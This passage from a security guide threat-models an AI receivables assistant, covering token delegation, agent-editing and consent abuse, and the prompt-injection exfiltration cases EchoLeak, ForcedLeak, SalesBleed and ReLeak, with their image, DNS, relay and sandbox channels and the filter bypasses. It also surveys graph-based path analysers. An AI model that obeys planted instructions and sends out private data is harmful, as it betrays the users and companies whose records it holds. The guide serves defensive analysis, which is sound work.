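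To prevent this, the authorisation server has to narrow the rights at each exchange, so no new token allows more than the one it replaces. The chain would then reach 28 contracts. RFC 8693 permits this narrowing but doesn't require it.

Broad requests widen access too. A token that covers several services and several kinds of action allows every combination of them. If the credit agent requests "read" and "write" at both the contract library and the ledger, it gets four rights, even if it only needed to read contracts and write to the ledger.

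Authority is also harder to revoke in a chain. Exchanging a token creates no lasting link between the old one and the new one, so revoking the clerk's token doesn't necessarily revoke the tokens the agents derived from it. If the last token in the chain is valid for an hour, the credit agent could keep using it for up to an hour after the clerk's access ends.

All this assumes that the request carries the clerk's identity. If the credit agent uses a service account, the record loses the clerk's identity at the first step, and the library applies the credit agent's full permissions. A low-privilege agent that can send requests to a high-privilege one can then do much of what the other can, so agents that coordinate others deserve particular attention.

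### When editing one agent gives power over others

Anyone who can edit an agent also has a form of authority over whatever the agent can reach. Someone who can rewrite the assistant's instructions can make it search the contract library with the builder's credentials, even if they can't open the library themselves. A flaw in Google's Dialogflow CX, a service for building customer-service chatbots, showed that the authority gained from editing an agent can extend even further.

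Varonis' *Rogue Agent* (2026) describes an attack on Google's Dialogflow that the security company tried only in its own Google Cloud account. Dialogflow lets developers add their own Python code to an agent. Within a project (Google's unit for grouping cloud resources), all agents with such code ran it in one shared environment, where it could change files. With permission to edit a single agent, the researchers replaced the file that ran the code for all of them. They could then read other agents' conversations and make those agents ask users to re-enter their passwords. An attacker could then restore the first agent's original code so that its settings looked normal. The customer's logs did not record that the file had been replaced.

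This permission in effect covered every agent in the project that used custom code, although in the access settings it appeared to concern only one. According to The Hacker News (2026), the attacker would already have needed that permission, so the realistic suspects were a malicious insider or someone who had taken over a developer's account. Varonis reported the flaw in November 2025, and Google fully fixed it in June 2026. Varonis knew of no real attacks.

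Google's platforms have had related problems with shared identities. Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Dialogflow Service Agent Token Leak and Abuse* describes an earlier flaw that let someone with access to one Dialogflow agent take over the service agent, a privileged account that Dialogflow itself uses. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined an agent on Google's Vertex AI platform and found that the default permissions of a single service agent were broad enough to give the researchers privileged access to data in the customer's project. Google responded by documenting more explicitly how Vertex AI uses accounts and agents.

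A map that shows each agent in its own box would miss all three cases. The team should also record who can edit each agent, where its code runs and which other agents share its account. If two agents share an environment that either can change, it is safest to assume that anyone who controls one controls both.

### Old consent and a new agent

An attacker may not need an existing agent. Zenity's *One Click, One Attacker-Controlled Agentic Insider* (2026) describes a flaw in ChatGPT's Workspace Agents, the shared agents covered by OpenAI's security overview. A ChatGPT link could contain instructions for the tool that builds agents. If an employee clicked it, the tool created an agent, connected it to the employee's apps, turned off approval prompts, published the agent and put it on a schedule.

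The Decoder's *One tampered ChatGPT link could spawn a rogue AI agent* notes that no new consent page appeared, because the employee had already authorised ChatGPT to use those apps. In Zenity's demonstration, the agent checked the employee's Outlook mailbox every five minutes for messages from the attacker with "TASK" in the subject line and carried out the instructions in them.

The employee had consented to a product, and the product applied that consent to an agent created later. The agent's requests to the mailbox and the file store appeared to come from the employee. Zenity reported the flaw on 4 June 2026, and OpenAI removed the link feature that caused it within four days. TechRadar's *Experts warn ChatGPT's Workspace Agent Builder can be hijacked* reports that no abuse was detected.

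An existing connection therefore needs its own entry in the parts list, noting which agents can use it and who can create more such agents. Deleting a hostile agent would also leave the employee's connections in place, so the next hostile agent could use them.

### What is known about the Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.34 billion in digital assets from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Makhana Mornings' *Binance's incident report puts developer access in focus* (2026) summarises the exchange's preliminary account, in which an engineer downloaded a malicious technical test during a fake recruitment process. The attackers then moved across developers' devices and reached a service that authorises transfers from the exchange's wallets. EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026) reports that the intrusion also involved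 a tampered developer download, and that Binance's internal AI tools helped the attackers reach wallet engineers' devices.

```
fake job test, tampered download --> developer's device --> internal AI tool
        --> wallet engineers' devices --> service that authorises transfers
```

The victim provided the broad sequence of events and is still investigating. The preliminary report doesn't establish that an AI planned or carried out the theft by itself. In late November, Binance's co-chief executive, Yi He, said that overly broad permissions granted during the introduction of internal AI tools may have contributed, according to InternetUA's *Binance пов’язала злам на $6,3 млрд із надмірними дозволами для ШІ* (2026) (roughly, "Binance linked the $6.3 billion hack to excessive permissions for AI"). Investigators had not yet established the final technical cause.

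It is therefore too early to blame the theft on impersonation, service accounts or any other specific failure. If Binance's account is correct, the tool let the attackers move from devices they had already compromised to those of people with more authority. A threat model for an internal tool should cover what someone could do with it from an ordinary employee's stolen laptop. *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (Cabral, 2026) reports that Binance withdrew credentials associated with the affected engineers after the theft.

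### Official guidance and unfinished standards

In May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and cyber security agencies from the other Five Eyes countries (Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) published joint guidance titled *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. The guidance treats privilege as a key concern and illustrates it with a hypothetical procurement agent. A company gives the agent broad access to finance systems, email and contracts, and reviews its permissions only at launch. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses the agent's privileges to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look legitimate because the actions come from a trusted agent.

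The guidance recommends that each agent have its own identity and keys, and no more access than its task needs. Credentials should expire when the task is finished. Systems should check permissions at every request, because an attacker can exploit a permission decision that an agent stored at start-up. An agent should not be able to change its own privileges. It should be able to pass authority to another agent only with an expiry time and a record of who granted what to whom.

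These measures would limit the reach of most of the attacks above and make them easier to trace. They are less useful against a misled agent that stays within its permissions. The agencies recommend that agents prove their identity cryptographically before each privileged call, but an agent obeying a note planted by a customer would pass that check because it is still the company's agent.

The agencies also advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. The receivables assistant reads customers' financial data and can write off debts, so using it goes against that advice. A company that uses it anyway should say so in the threat model and explain why.

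Standards for recording delegation are still incomplete. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, observes that existing specifications provide the parts, including the `act` field, but no consistent way to use them across different kinds of token. They also lack a common way to indicate what type of party an actor is, or whether a receiving system supports delegation. The draft, dated 30 April 2026, proposes rules to address these gaps, but it was an individual's proposal with an expiry date of 1 November, not an adopted standard.

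In February 2026, the cybersecurity centre at NIST, the US standards agency, asked for comments on a concept paper for a possible project to demonstrate how existing identity standards could apply to software and AI agents. For now, a company that connects products from several vendors must check for itself whether the clerk's identity is preserved at each step.

### The authority sheet for the receivables assistant

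The team can now add reach and traceability to the identities on its map:

| Tool | Acting identity | What a planted instruction could reach | Who appears in the receiving system's log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search customer records | The clerk | Records the clerk may open | The clerk |
| Search contract library | The builder | 5,000 contracts | The builder |
| Search mailbox | Service account | The whole shared mailbox | The service account |
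| Send email | Service account | Any recipient | The service account |
| Update ledger | Service account | Any entry the account may change | The service account |
| Fetch web page | None | Any public web address | No one at the company by name |

The contract library has the widest gap between what the clerk may do and what the assistant can do for her. The ledger has the weakest record-keeping relative to its importance. If two clerks make changes through the assistant in the same minute and someone's debt disappears, the ledger's log will list both changes under one service account, so it won't show which clerk's request removed the debt. The agent platform may record each conversation, but the finance team can match those records to the ledger only if both systems store a common request number.

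## Finding every way information can leave

A planted instruction could make the receivables assistant use the builder's credentials to open any of 5,000 contracts. The attacker gains nothing until their text reaches a place where an outsider can read it, so the team needs a full list of the assistant's outbound channels.

A list of tools is a good start, but it covers only what the agent itself can send. In several recent attacks, the data was sent by another program, such as a browser displaying the agent's reply, a chat service preparing a link preview, or a background process opening a saved file.

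### The search, from obvious to easily missed

The team first lists the tools designed to send information, then traces everything the agent writes to wherever it ends up. For each channel, the team records what triggers a transmission, how much information it can carry and which log would show it.

| Channel | What triggers the transmission | How much it can carry | Which log would show it |
|---|---|---|---|
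| Messages and uploads | The agent, through a tool | Whole documents | The mail or file service's log |
| Web addresses the agent requests | The agent, through a tool or code it runs | Usually a few thousand characters per address | The network log of the machine that runs the tool |
| Images and link previews | The program that displays the agent's text | Usually a few thousand characters per address | The reader's network log, or only the chat service's |
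| Domain-name lookups | Any machine about to contact a named site | At most 253 characters per name | The log of the company's or platform's name server |
| Writes to places outsiders can read | The agent writes, and an outsider reads later | Whole documents | The destination's log of changes |
| Approved services that forward data | The service's own servers | Whatever the service will forward | The company's log, but only as a request to the approved service |
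| People | Someone who clicks, pastes or repeats | Anything from a password to a document | Often none |

The rating sheets already cover messages and uploads. The team should check that the sheets also include calendar invitations, support tickets and shared file links, which can all reach outsiders without looking like email. The team should then look at the tools that accept a web address. Besides the fetch tool, these may include one that imports a file from a link and any tool that runs code.

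Displaying the agent's text can trigger network requests, so the team lists every program that shows it, such as a web page, a phone app, a mail program or Slack. Each may have different rules for loading images and previews. The team can test each program by hosting a harmless image on a server it controls, putting the image's address in a reply, and checking the server's log for requests. The log also shows which machine requested the image. A browser usually makes the request from the reader's computer, but Slack prepares link previews on its own servers, so the company's network log would not include those requests.

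Data can also leave through domain-name lookups, which are harder to notice. Before a computer contacts a website, it has to look up the site's numerical address. That query can reach a name server run by the domain's owner, so an attacker who owns a domain can read any data that a misled agent adds to the front of the domain name. The lookup can succeed even if a firewall then blocks the connection to the site.

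When the agent writes something, the team has to check who can read the destination now, because access may have changed since someone set the agent up. Markovic (2026), in *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos*, reports that AI coding agents posted more than 13,000 internal screenshots to public GitHub repositories, some of them showing billing records. This exposed the data whether or not anyone copied the images. The images came from over 300 organisations and became public during AI-assisted code reviews, according to The Hacker News' *AI Coding Agents Exposed 13,000 Internal Images, Including Billing Records, on GitHub* (2026).

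The team considers people last because no configuration setting shows what they will do. A misled agent can give a clerk a link with a customer's balance hidden in its address, and clicking the link sends the balance to that site. It can also ask the clerk to read a caller a "reference number" that actually contains private data. The team finds these channels by asking who acts on the agent's answers and whom those people talk to.

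### EchoLeak

Aim Labs, a research team now part of the security company Cato Networks, published an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot in June 2025. An attacker could take any data from Copilot's context by sending one email, without the user clicking on anything, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*.

```
 attacker's email -----------> Copilot's search --+
 user's own mail and files --> Copilot's search --+--> CONTEXT WINDOW --> reply
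 reply with image address --> user's browser --> Microsoft Teams --> attacker's server
```

The email's instructions were worded for a human reader and never mentioned an AI, so Microsoft's filter for injected instructions let the email through. Copilot later retrieved it along with the user's private documents and followed the instructions, putting the most sensitive text into an image URL.

Two more defences should have kept the data in that address from reaching the attacker. Copilot removed outside links and images from its replies, but it missed those written in a less common format. The user's browser loaded images only from approved domains, but one approved address belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that fetched outside addresses on request. The browser contacted that service, which passed the data to the attacker.

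Aim Labs called this an "LLM scope violation" because an outsider's text made the model use data that the outsider had no right to see. Two days after the flaw was made public, Abdullahi (2025) reported in *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* that Microsoft had mitigated it and said no customers were affected.

The image channel was already two years old by then. Zenity traces it to June 2023, when the security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated it on a Bing agent. Willison lists data-stealing attacks on more than a dozen products since April 2023 and observes that vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by closing the channel the attack had used. These fixes block the published attack, but the model can still follow a planted instruction, so an attack that uses another open channel can still work.

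### Why an approved domain can still leak

An allowlist names the domains that a program may contact and blocks the rest. On a web page, it is often a content security policy, which limits where the browser may load images and other content from. This stops the simplest leaks, since an attacker's own domain will rarely be on the list. But data sent to an allowed domain can still end up somewhere else.

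An approved service may relay requests, as Teams did in EchoLeak. In June 2026, researchers described SearchLeak, another attack on Copilot, which started when a user clicked a link. Copilot's policy allowed a Bing image-search address, and Cloud Security Alliance explains that Bing's server would then fetch an address the attacker controlled. The image request also left before the software had finished cleaning the reply, so a filter has to finish before anything appears on the screen. The link the user clicked was on a Microsoft domain, so phishing filters might not have caught it, as ThaiCERT points out in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* (2026).

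An approved domain may also host other customers' accounts. Suppose the company approves a file-sharing service because its lawyers store contracts there. An attacker can open an account with the same service, and uploads to both accounts go to the same domain. The GitHub demonstration had this problem too, since the private repositories and the public pull request were on the same site. For such services, the list has to specify the account or folder, if the software allows it.

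Finally, an approved domain can change owner. ForcedLeak, a 2025 attack on Salesforce's agent platform, Agentforce, used a domain whose registration had expired. Dataconomy (2025) reports that Salesforce's content security policy still approved the domain, so whoever registered it next could receive data there. Willison, in *ForcedLeak*, calls the rest of the attack a classic image leak. Noma Security, which found the flaw, told Salesforce on 28 July 2025. By 8 September, Salesforce had stopped its agents from sending output to untrusted addresses, according to TechNadu's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Exposed CRM Data*. A company that keeps its own allowlist should record each domain's owner and registration expiry date, and delete unused entries.

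### SalesBleed

Zenity had found a way past that fix less than nine months later. Like ForcedLeak, the attack began with the Salesforce feature that lets strangers submit sales enquiries through a public web form. Salesforce stores each enquiry as a record called a lead.

```
 stranger's web form --> lead record --+
 account records ----------------------+--> CONTEXT WINDOW --> reply or Slack message
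 reply with image address ---> employee's browser -------> attacker's server
 Slack message with link ----> Slack's preview service --> attacker's server
```

When an employee asked Agentforce to process the lead, the agent followed the instructions in it and collected data from other records. Poireault (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*, mentions company names and deal sizes, but the same tool could have fetched any other data it had access to.

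Salesforce's Trusted URLs filter should have removed the attacker's address, but it mishandled some domain endings and character sequences (Antipov, 2026, *Один вредоносный лид против всей CRM*, roughly "One malicious lead against the whole customer database"). After the data had left, the employee could see a notice that security policy had blocked the content. An on-screen warning is therefore poor evidence that a filter works, and a tester should check whether data reached the receiving server.

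Antipov describes the first leak as an image request, and Poireault as a domain-name lookup. Both can be right, because a browser has to look up an image's domain before loading the image, and the lookup sends out any data in the domain name. A team that logged only completed web requests could miss the leak.

In the second leak, Slack itself contacted the attacker's server as soon as the link appeared in a message. Another flaw let the agent post in Slack threads without asking the user or clearly showing who had triggered the post. An outsider could use this to make a trusted agent send phishing messages to colleagues, who might then give away information themselves. The lead also stayed in the database, where any later request about it could set off the attack again.

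Zenity reported the flaws on 1 June 2026 and confirmed on 19 August (18 August according to Poireault) that Salesforce had fixed the filter. Salesforce then made Slack posts show who had initiated them, and by 21 September it required the user's confirmation for risky Slack actions by default. In *Salesforce Agentforceの「SalesBleed」脆弱性* (roughly, "The 'SalesBleed' vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce"), 三村 (2026) found no reports of real abuse in public sources. 三村 also notes that Trusted URLs is one layer of defence and was never a way to stop prompt injection itself.

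### ReLeak

*ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026), a follow-up to EchoLeak by the same team, presents three more attacks on Copilot. Each started with an email that the user never had to open. An ordinary question to Copilot brought the email into the context window.

```
 image address in reply ---> user's browser --> Bing ---------> attacker's server
 link in a saved file -----> Microsoft's file processing -----> attacker's server
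 code in Copilot's sandbox -----------------------------------> attacker's server
```

Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, describes two exits. The first combined an image with a relay, as EchoLeak and SearchLeak had done, and Bing was again the relay. In the second, Copilot saved a document, such as a Word file or PDF, with confidential data in a link, and the data left later when Microsoft's own systems processed the file. Neither a tool call nor a displayed reply would have revealed this, so the search for exits also has to cover saved files and the programs that later open them.

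The third exit was Copilot's code interpreter, which runs Python in a sandbox. Microsoft documented the sandbox as having no outbound connection, but AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) notes that the block failed. Microsoft rated this flaw critical, at 8.6 out of 10, perhaps because code can send far more data than an image address can. Settings need checking as much as documentation does. Switching off web search in Atlassian's Rovo assistant did not close the outbound channel, according to PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls*.

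Cato reported the flaws between 29 July and 20 August. Microsoft fixed the code interpreter on 17 September, the saved files on 11 November and the Bing route on 15 November. It made all the changes on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Cato knows of no real attacks that used the flaws.

Researchers disclosed EchoLeak, SalesBleed and ReLeak, and there are no known thefts using them. But customers would have had trouble detecting a theft, because Slack's preview service and Microsoft's file processing ran on the vendors' machines, and a request through Bing looks like ordinary traffic in a company's log. Only the vendors could search properly for earlier attacks of these kinds. A customer can ask its vendor whether it has searched, and how far back its logs go.

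### The receivables assistant's channels

The search finds three outbound channels for the receivables assistant: the email tool, the fetch tool and the chat reply. A list of tools would leave out the chat reply.

To compare how much each channel can carry, suppose an attacker wants a list of the 500 customers with overdue invoices. At 60 characters for each name and balance, the list is 30,000 characters long. An address can comfortably carry about 2,000 characters, so the attacker would need 15 addresses.

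| Channel | What triggers it | To send the whole list | Where it would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email to any address | The assistant | One message | The shared mailbox and the mail log |
| Web addresses requested by the fetch tool | The assistant, on the platform's servers | 15 requests | The platform's log |
| Links and images in chat replies | The clerk's browser, or the clerk by clicking | 15 images | The company's web log, if the browser's traffic passes through it |

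Limiting the length of web addresses would slow the theft of the whole list, but a single customer's bank details would still fit in one address. Where requests are logged may matter more than how long the addresses can be. The company can search its own mail log, but the agent platform supplies the fetch tool, so the company has to ask the vendor whether it logs each address and how long it keeps those logs. Requests for images might not appear in the company's web log if a clerk works from home.

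The other four kinds of channel add checks but no new rows. Both the fetch tool and the clerk's browser look up domain names. An attacker could send out the customer list in about 150 lookups carrying 200 characters each, though converting the list to characters that domain names allow would increase the number of lookups. The team should find out whether anyone logs lookups on the platform's servers and the clerks' laptops. At this company, customers can't see ledger entries in their portal, so the ledger isn't a public destination. The company's MCP servers don't forward data to other services. Clerks may pass on what the assistant tells them, which the team records under chat replies.

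The team also notes that an email can contain an image. Even if the assistant could email only the finance team, a colleague's mail program might load the image and send customer data to the server hosting it. The company would therefore have to restrict what an email can contain as well as who can receive it, and the clerks would lose some formatting. If the company later lets clerks use the assistant in Slack, the third row of the table will need another entry, because Slack's servers could request a link before any clerk has seen it.

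## Tracing the dangerous paths through the map

The receivables assistant's map now shows which datasets outsiders can write to, which hold secrets, whose permissions each tool uses and how information can leave. The team can use it to list the routes open to an attacker, first by following a single task by hand and then by searching the whole map.

### Following the mark by hand

In June 2026, the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (CSA) released an addendum on agents to its guidelines for securing AI systems. CSA's *Securing Agentic AI* (2026) suggests mapping an agent's workflows to find the points where an attacker could exploit a weakness. NVIDIA's *Agentic Autonomy Levels and Security* describes a way to find those points, called taint tracing. On paper it goes like this:

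1. Mark every input that an outsider could have written.
2. Carry the mark to every step that the input may influence. Once marked text reaches the model, everything the model produces afterwards is marked too, including the arguments it chooses for tools.
3. Stop wherever a marked step reads something sensitive, changes something or sends something out, and write down what an attacker could do there.

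In a running system, the software would do the stopping, by blocking the tool or asking a person to authorise it again.

Suppose a clerk asks the assistant to check whether Harrow Tiles is late paying, look for news about the company, correct the due date in the ledger and email a summary to the finance team.

| Step | Marked before the step? | What the analyst writes down |
|---|---|---|
| Read the clerk's request | No | Nothing |
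| Search contract library | No | A sensitive read, but no outsider's text has reached the model yet |
| Search customer records | No | The mark starts here, because the notes field contains the customer's text. The same search returns sensitive data |
| Fetch a news page | Yes | A transmission, since the model chooses the address. The page also brings in a second outsider's text |
| Update ledger | Yes | A change |
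| Email the summary | Yes | A transmission |
| Reply to the clerk | Yes | A transmission, through links and images |

The library search looks safe in this trace only because it came early. The assistant runs in a loop, so the model can search the library again after reading the customer's note, and a planted note could contain instructions to do so. The second search would be a marked, sensitive read of a library where the builder's credentials give access to 5,000 contracts. Tracing one task can therefore reveal some of the dangerous steps but cannot show that the others are safe.

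### Fixed workflows and free loops

NVIDIA sorts AI systems into four levels by how freely the model decides what happens next. At level 0, one request produces one call to one model. At level 1, the system makes several calls in a fixed order. At level 2, the model chooses between branches at fixed points, but the workflow never loops back. At level 3, the model decides freely which tools to call, whether to change its plan and when to stop. The receivables assistant is at level 3.

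A higher level makes tracing harder but doesn't necessarily make the system more dangerous. A level 3 agent may be fairly safe if it has no sensitive tools, and a sensitive tool may be fairly safe in a fixed workflow that keeps outsiders' text away from it.

The addendum's worked examples cover different degrees of autonomy and include coding assistants, fraud detection and a system that automatically takes on new clients. In a simple invented version of the client system, the steps run in a fixed order. A model reads the applicant's form, looks up the firm's internal risk notes on the applicant, and writes the applicant a confirmation email. The mark starts at the form and passes through the model to the email, so an applicant could hide an instruction in the form to include the risk notes. If the designer has the model write the email before the software fetches the notes, the email can't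 contain them. NVIDIA finds that reordering of this kind is often enough at level 1.

At level 3, there is no fixed order of steps to rearrange. The receivables assistant has six tools, so there are 6^10, or about 60 million, possible sequences of ten calls. NVIDIA calls taint tracing "almost intractable" in the general case for such systems, because a taint mark that enters the loop can reach any later step. This seriously hinders predicting what the agent will do, but it matters less for a threat model, which only has to establish what the agent could do.

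### Searching the map as a graph

The team's map is already close to a graph, which is a set of points (nodes) joined by lines (edges). Its nodes are the datasets, context windows, tools and outbound channels, and an edge from one node to another means that data from the first can influence the second. The team uses the ratings from the earlier steps to label nodes as untrusted, sensitive, outbound, or able to change something of value.

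The search starts from each untrusted source and follows the edges:

```
for each untrusted source U:
    reached = every node that the edges lead to from U
    for each tool T in reached that changes something of value:
        record the tampering path   U --> T
    for each sensitive source S that can supply data to a node in reached:
        for each outbound channel C in reached that data from S can also reach:
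            record the disclosure path   U --> S --> C
```

The second line is a standard operation. A breadth-first search visits a node's neighbours, then their neighbours, and never expands the same node twice, so the loop in the agent causes no trouble. The work grows with the number of nodes and edges, not with the number of possible call sequences.

Real attacks don't have to follow the order that the notation `U --> S --> C` suggests. If the clerk has already asked about a contract, its prices are in the context window when the agent reads a hostile web page, and the page's instructions only have to make the agent send the prices out. The search covers this case because it checks whether both kinds of data can reach the channel, regardless of which arrives first.

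Invariant Labs (2025) built toxic flow analysis on the same idea. The method graphs the sequences in which an agent could use its tools, labels each tool for trust, sensitivity and possible leaks, and then identifies and scores the dangerous sequences. It can combine the agent's settings with records of its behaviour in use. The company released a preview in MCP-scan, its free scanner for agents and MCP servers on a user's own machine.

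Invariant Labs says such a method is needed because an agent may combine its tools in any way, so a thorough tester would have to consider every possible set of them. An agent with *n* tools has 2^*n* such sets. The receivables assistant has only 64, but an agent with 30 tools has over a billion, and having 30 tools is not unusual once someone has connected a few MCP servers.

Labels make almost all of this work unnecessary. A set of tools allows a disclosure only if its tools can take in an outsider's text, read something sensitive and send data out. Adding more tools to a set that can do all three doesn't make it safe, so the analyst can look for dangerous trios and ignore the larger sets that contain them. With 30 tools there are at most 30 × 30 × 30, or 27,000, trios to check, even if one tool may fill several roles. A tampering path needs only a pair. Zhao and colleagues sorted tools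 into the same three roles in their survey of public MCP servers.

Searching the map is most useful when a system has several agents. *AgentFlow* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a research agent that can search the web and an operations agent that can send email. Neither can do both, so anyone who checked them separately would probably pass them. However, the research agent can hand its task to the operations agent, and the two share a stored conversation, so a web page can influence an email. The paper's program, also called AgentFlow, finds such links in an agent's source code. It builds a graph with nodes for agents, prompts, models, tools, memory and controls, and edges that show how the parts belong together, where control can pass and where data can flow. The email tool in the example requires approval, so the graph has a control node on the edge leading to it.

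AgentFlow can't predict whether the research agent will hand over its task, so it includes every transfer the program allows. Across 5,399 agent programs, the researchers found 238 risky routes from a prompt to a powerful tool.

The search can also run backwards, which saves effort if there are only a few dangerous endpoints. *Can Agents Trust Their Skills?* (2026) starts from operations that use an agent's powers and traces the code that calls them back to text that a skill's writer controls. This produced 1,566 paths in 11 agents. It then runs tests with a harmless marker in the skill's text to find which paths are real failures of trust.

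### Thirty paths through the receivables assistant

The receivables assistant has a single context window, which every dataset can write to and every tool call comes out of. The search result is therefore a simple multiplication:

```
 UNTRUSTED               SENSITIVE               OUTBOUND
 customer records        customer records        send email
 shared mailbox     x    shared mailbox     x    fetch web page    = 27 disclosure paths
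 web pages               contract library        chat reply

 UNTRUSTED               CHANGES SOMETHING
 customer records
 shared mailbox     x    update ledger                             =  3 tampering paths
 web pages
```

One of the 30 paths runs from web pages through the contract library to the fetch tool, which also retrieves the web pages at the start. A clerk asks for recent news about a customer, and one of the retrieved pages contains hidden instructions for the model to look up a competitor's contract and then request a second page with the contract prices in its address.

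The count treats all 27 disclosure paths alike, but six are easier to exploit. In those six, customer records or the mailbox is both the untrusted and the sensitive source, so one search can be enough.

It also leaves out fraud by email, such as a message that gives customers false bank details. Each of the three untrusted sources could start such an attack, so counting the email tool as a target for tampering would raise the total to 33. The team should track these attacks on a separate list.

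The total number of paths is a poor way to compare agents because it depends on how detailed the map is. If the company split the ledger tool into three, the three tampering paths would become nine, even though the assistant could do nothing new.

### What automated analysers find

Several research teams have built programs that construct such a graph, search it and check at least some of the results. *AgentRaft* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests the whole sequence most thoroughly. Its program looks for cases where an agent accidentally passes on more than its user intended. In the paper's main example, a user asks an agent to send an auditor the date and amount of a payment. The tool that reads the file returns the complete record, and the agent also sends the auditor the card number and security code.

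AgentRaft first finds possible connections between tools by comparing what each tool returns with what the others accept, and a language model removes the connections that make no sense. A breadth-first search then lists every loop-free route from a tool that reads user data to one that shows data to a third party. For each route, another model writes five ordinary-sounding requests that should send the agent along it. AgentRaft runs the requests, tracks the data, and has three models vote on whether each extra data item was necessary for the task.

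The researchers built four test agents with 233 functions between them. AgentRaft tested 474 routes and reported 319 of them for exposing unnecessary data. People who read the records of those runs confirmed 295, so about 7.5% of the reports were false alarms.

It is harder to say how much AgentRaft missed. In one of the four settings, 150 requests written with the graph found 75 of 76 known leaking routes, while 300 written without it found less than 20%. But AgentRaft itself had found those 76 routes earlier, so the result shows that the graph makes the search much faster, not that the search finds almost every route. The graph also lacked 67 of the 720 connections that human annotators had identified, mostly because the tools' descriptions didn't make them clear, and later steps can't recover a route that depends on a missing connection.

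Removing connections that seem to make no sense is risky when tracing attacks. Lin and colleagues give an example of a false connection, the link from an email-reading tool to a file-reading tool, which doesn't normally need an email's text. But an attacker can write an email that tells the agent which file to open. A team that adapts this method to trace prompt injection should therefore keep every connection through the model, however odd it looks.

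In a second experiment, the researchers tested five existing agents, including Claude Code, Codex and OpenClaw, with the same tools and model. Unnecessary data left through 759 of the 2,337 routes that the requests triggered, or 32%. The requests were designed to trigger those routes, so the 32% doesn't measure how often the agents would leak in ordinary use. Claude Code exposed unnecessary data in 12% of successful runs and Codex in 34%. Both used the same model, so the difference must come from the software around it.

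Accidents like these can happen without an untrusted source. The receivables assistant has three sensitive sources and three outbound channels, so there are nine routes for accidental disclosure. Each route is also the second half of three of the 27 disclosure paths.

An analyser that starts from source code faces a different difficulty, because an operation that looks dangerous may be harmless in context. *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (Cui, 2026) illustrates this with three agent tools that run the same system command. The first passes the agent's input straight into the command. The second replaces the input with a fixed value before running the command. The third first checks the input against a list of permitted values. A search for the command alone would flag all three.

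Cui's program looks for the input to each such operation and the protections around it. In 67 collections of agent code, it found 23,866 sensitive operations in 51 minutes on an ordinary laptop. It could trace an input to 41% of them and found a possible protection for 13%. The tracing worked best on operations familiar from older software, such as writing files (84%), and worst on calls to external tools (11%) and browser control (2%). Failure to trace an input to an operation is therefore weak evidence that the operation is safe, particularly for the operations that agents use most.

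*AgentLens* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds the agent's built-in defences to the graph and then attacks each path it finds. If the agent follows a path only in the middle of a longer job, the program writes a conversation of several turns and delivers the attack at the right moment. The researchers tested five popular coding agents, and each test took about 40 minutes. A simpler program, described in *Agent Audit* (2026), scans an agent's code and settings in less than a second without running anything.

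| Analyser | What it reported | What a check confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | 319 routes that exposed unnecessary data | 295, from records of the runs |
| Lv and colleagues | 70 possible attack paths | 44 vulnerabilities, by carrying out the attack |
| *Agent Audit* | 46 weaknesses in prepared samples | 40 of the 42 known to be there |
| Cui | 22 sensitive behaviours, reproduced one by one | 1 vulnerability and 1 still undecided; protections covered the other 20 |

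These rows don't measure the same thing, so they don't rank the programs. Cui chose which behaviours to reproduce, so one in 22 is not a false-alarm rate for the 23,866 operations. The 26 paths on which Lv's team failed may be safe, or the attacks may not have been good enough. The standard of proof also makes a large difference, and each team designed the test in which its own program did well. Agent Audit found nearly every weakness in its own samples, but when Lv and colleagues tried it on another agent platform, Langflow, and counted only weaknesses that worked in practice, it found none. Their own program found 11, and an older one, AgentFuzz, found three.

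A company can use the fast scanners to find connections that nobody drew on the map, and the slower programs to show a doubtful colleague that a path is real. Neither kind covers harm from repetition very well. AgentRaft, for example, drops every route that returns to a tool already used, so it wouldn't detect that the receivables assistant could record the same payment repeatedly. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) looks for such loops, where an agent can repeat a costly action or a change without an effective limit. A team working by hand can ask, for each tool, what would happen if the agent called it a hundred times.

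### If everything reaches everything

The search returned 30 paths and flagged every possible combination (3 × 3 × 3 = 27), as it will for any capable agent with one context window. A reader could fairly object that this achieved nothing, because a warning that applies to everything doesn't help anyone decide what to do first.

Even a careful analyst can't always tell whether a text has materially influenced a model's later decisions. According to *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026), the question is undecidable in general, meaning that no procedure can answer it correctly in every case. The cautious course is to assume that the text did influence the model, and to keep the model's output marked as untrusted until a procedure outside the model clears it. The model can't clear its own output, since the attacker may have influenced that too. Without outside clearance, labels can only become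 less trusted, a problem that *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) calls "label creep".

The usual answer to a list without priorities is to rank the paths, for example by expected loss. All 27 disclosure paths may be open, but one that sends the whole customer list to a stranger deserves attention before one that reveals a single due date. Ranking sets priorities well but is less useful for deciding when to stop, because the paths are not independent. If the company prevents the assistant from emailing strangers, an attacker can send the same customer list through 15 web addresses. That path may have ranked far down the list only because email was easier.

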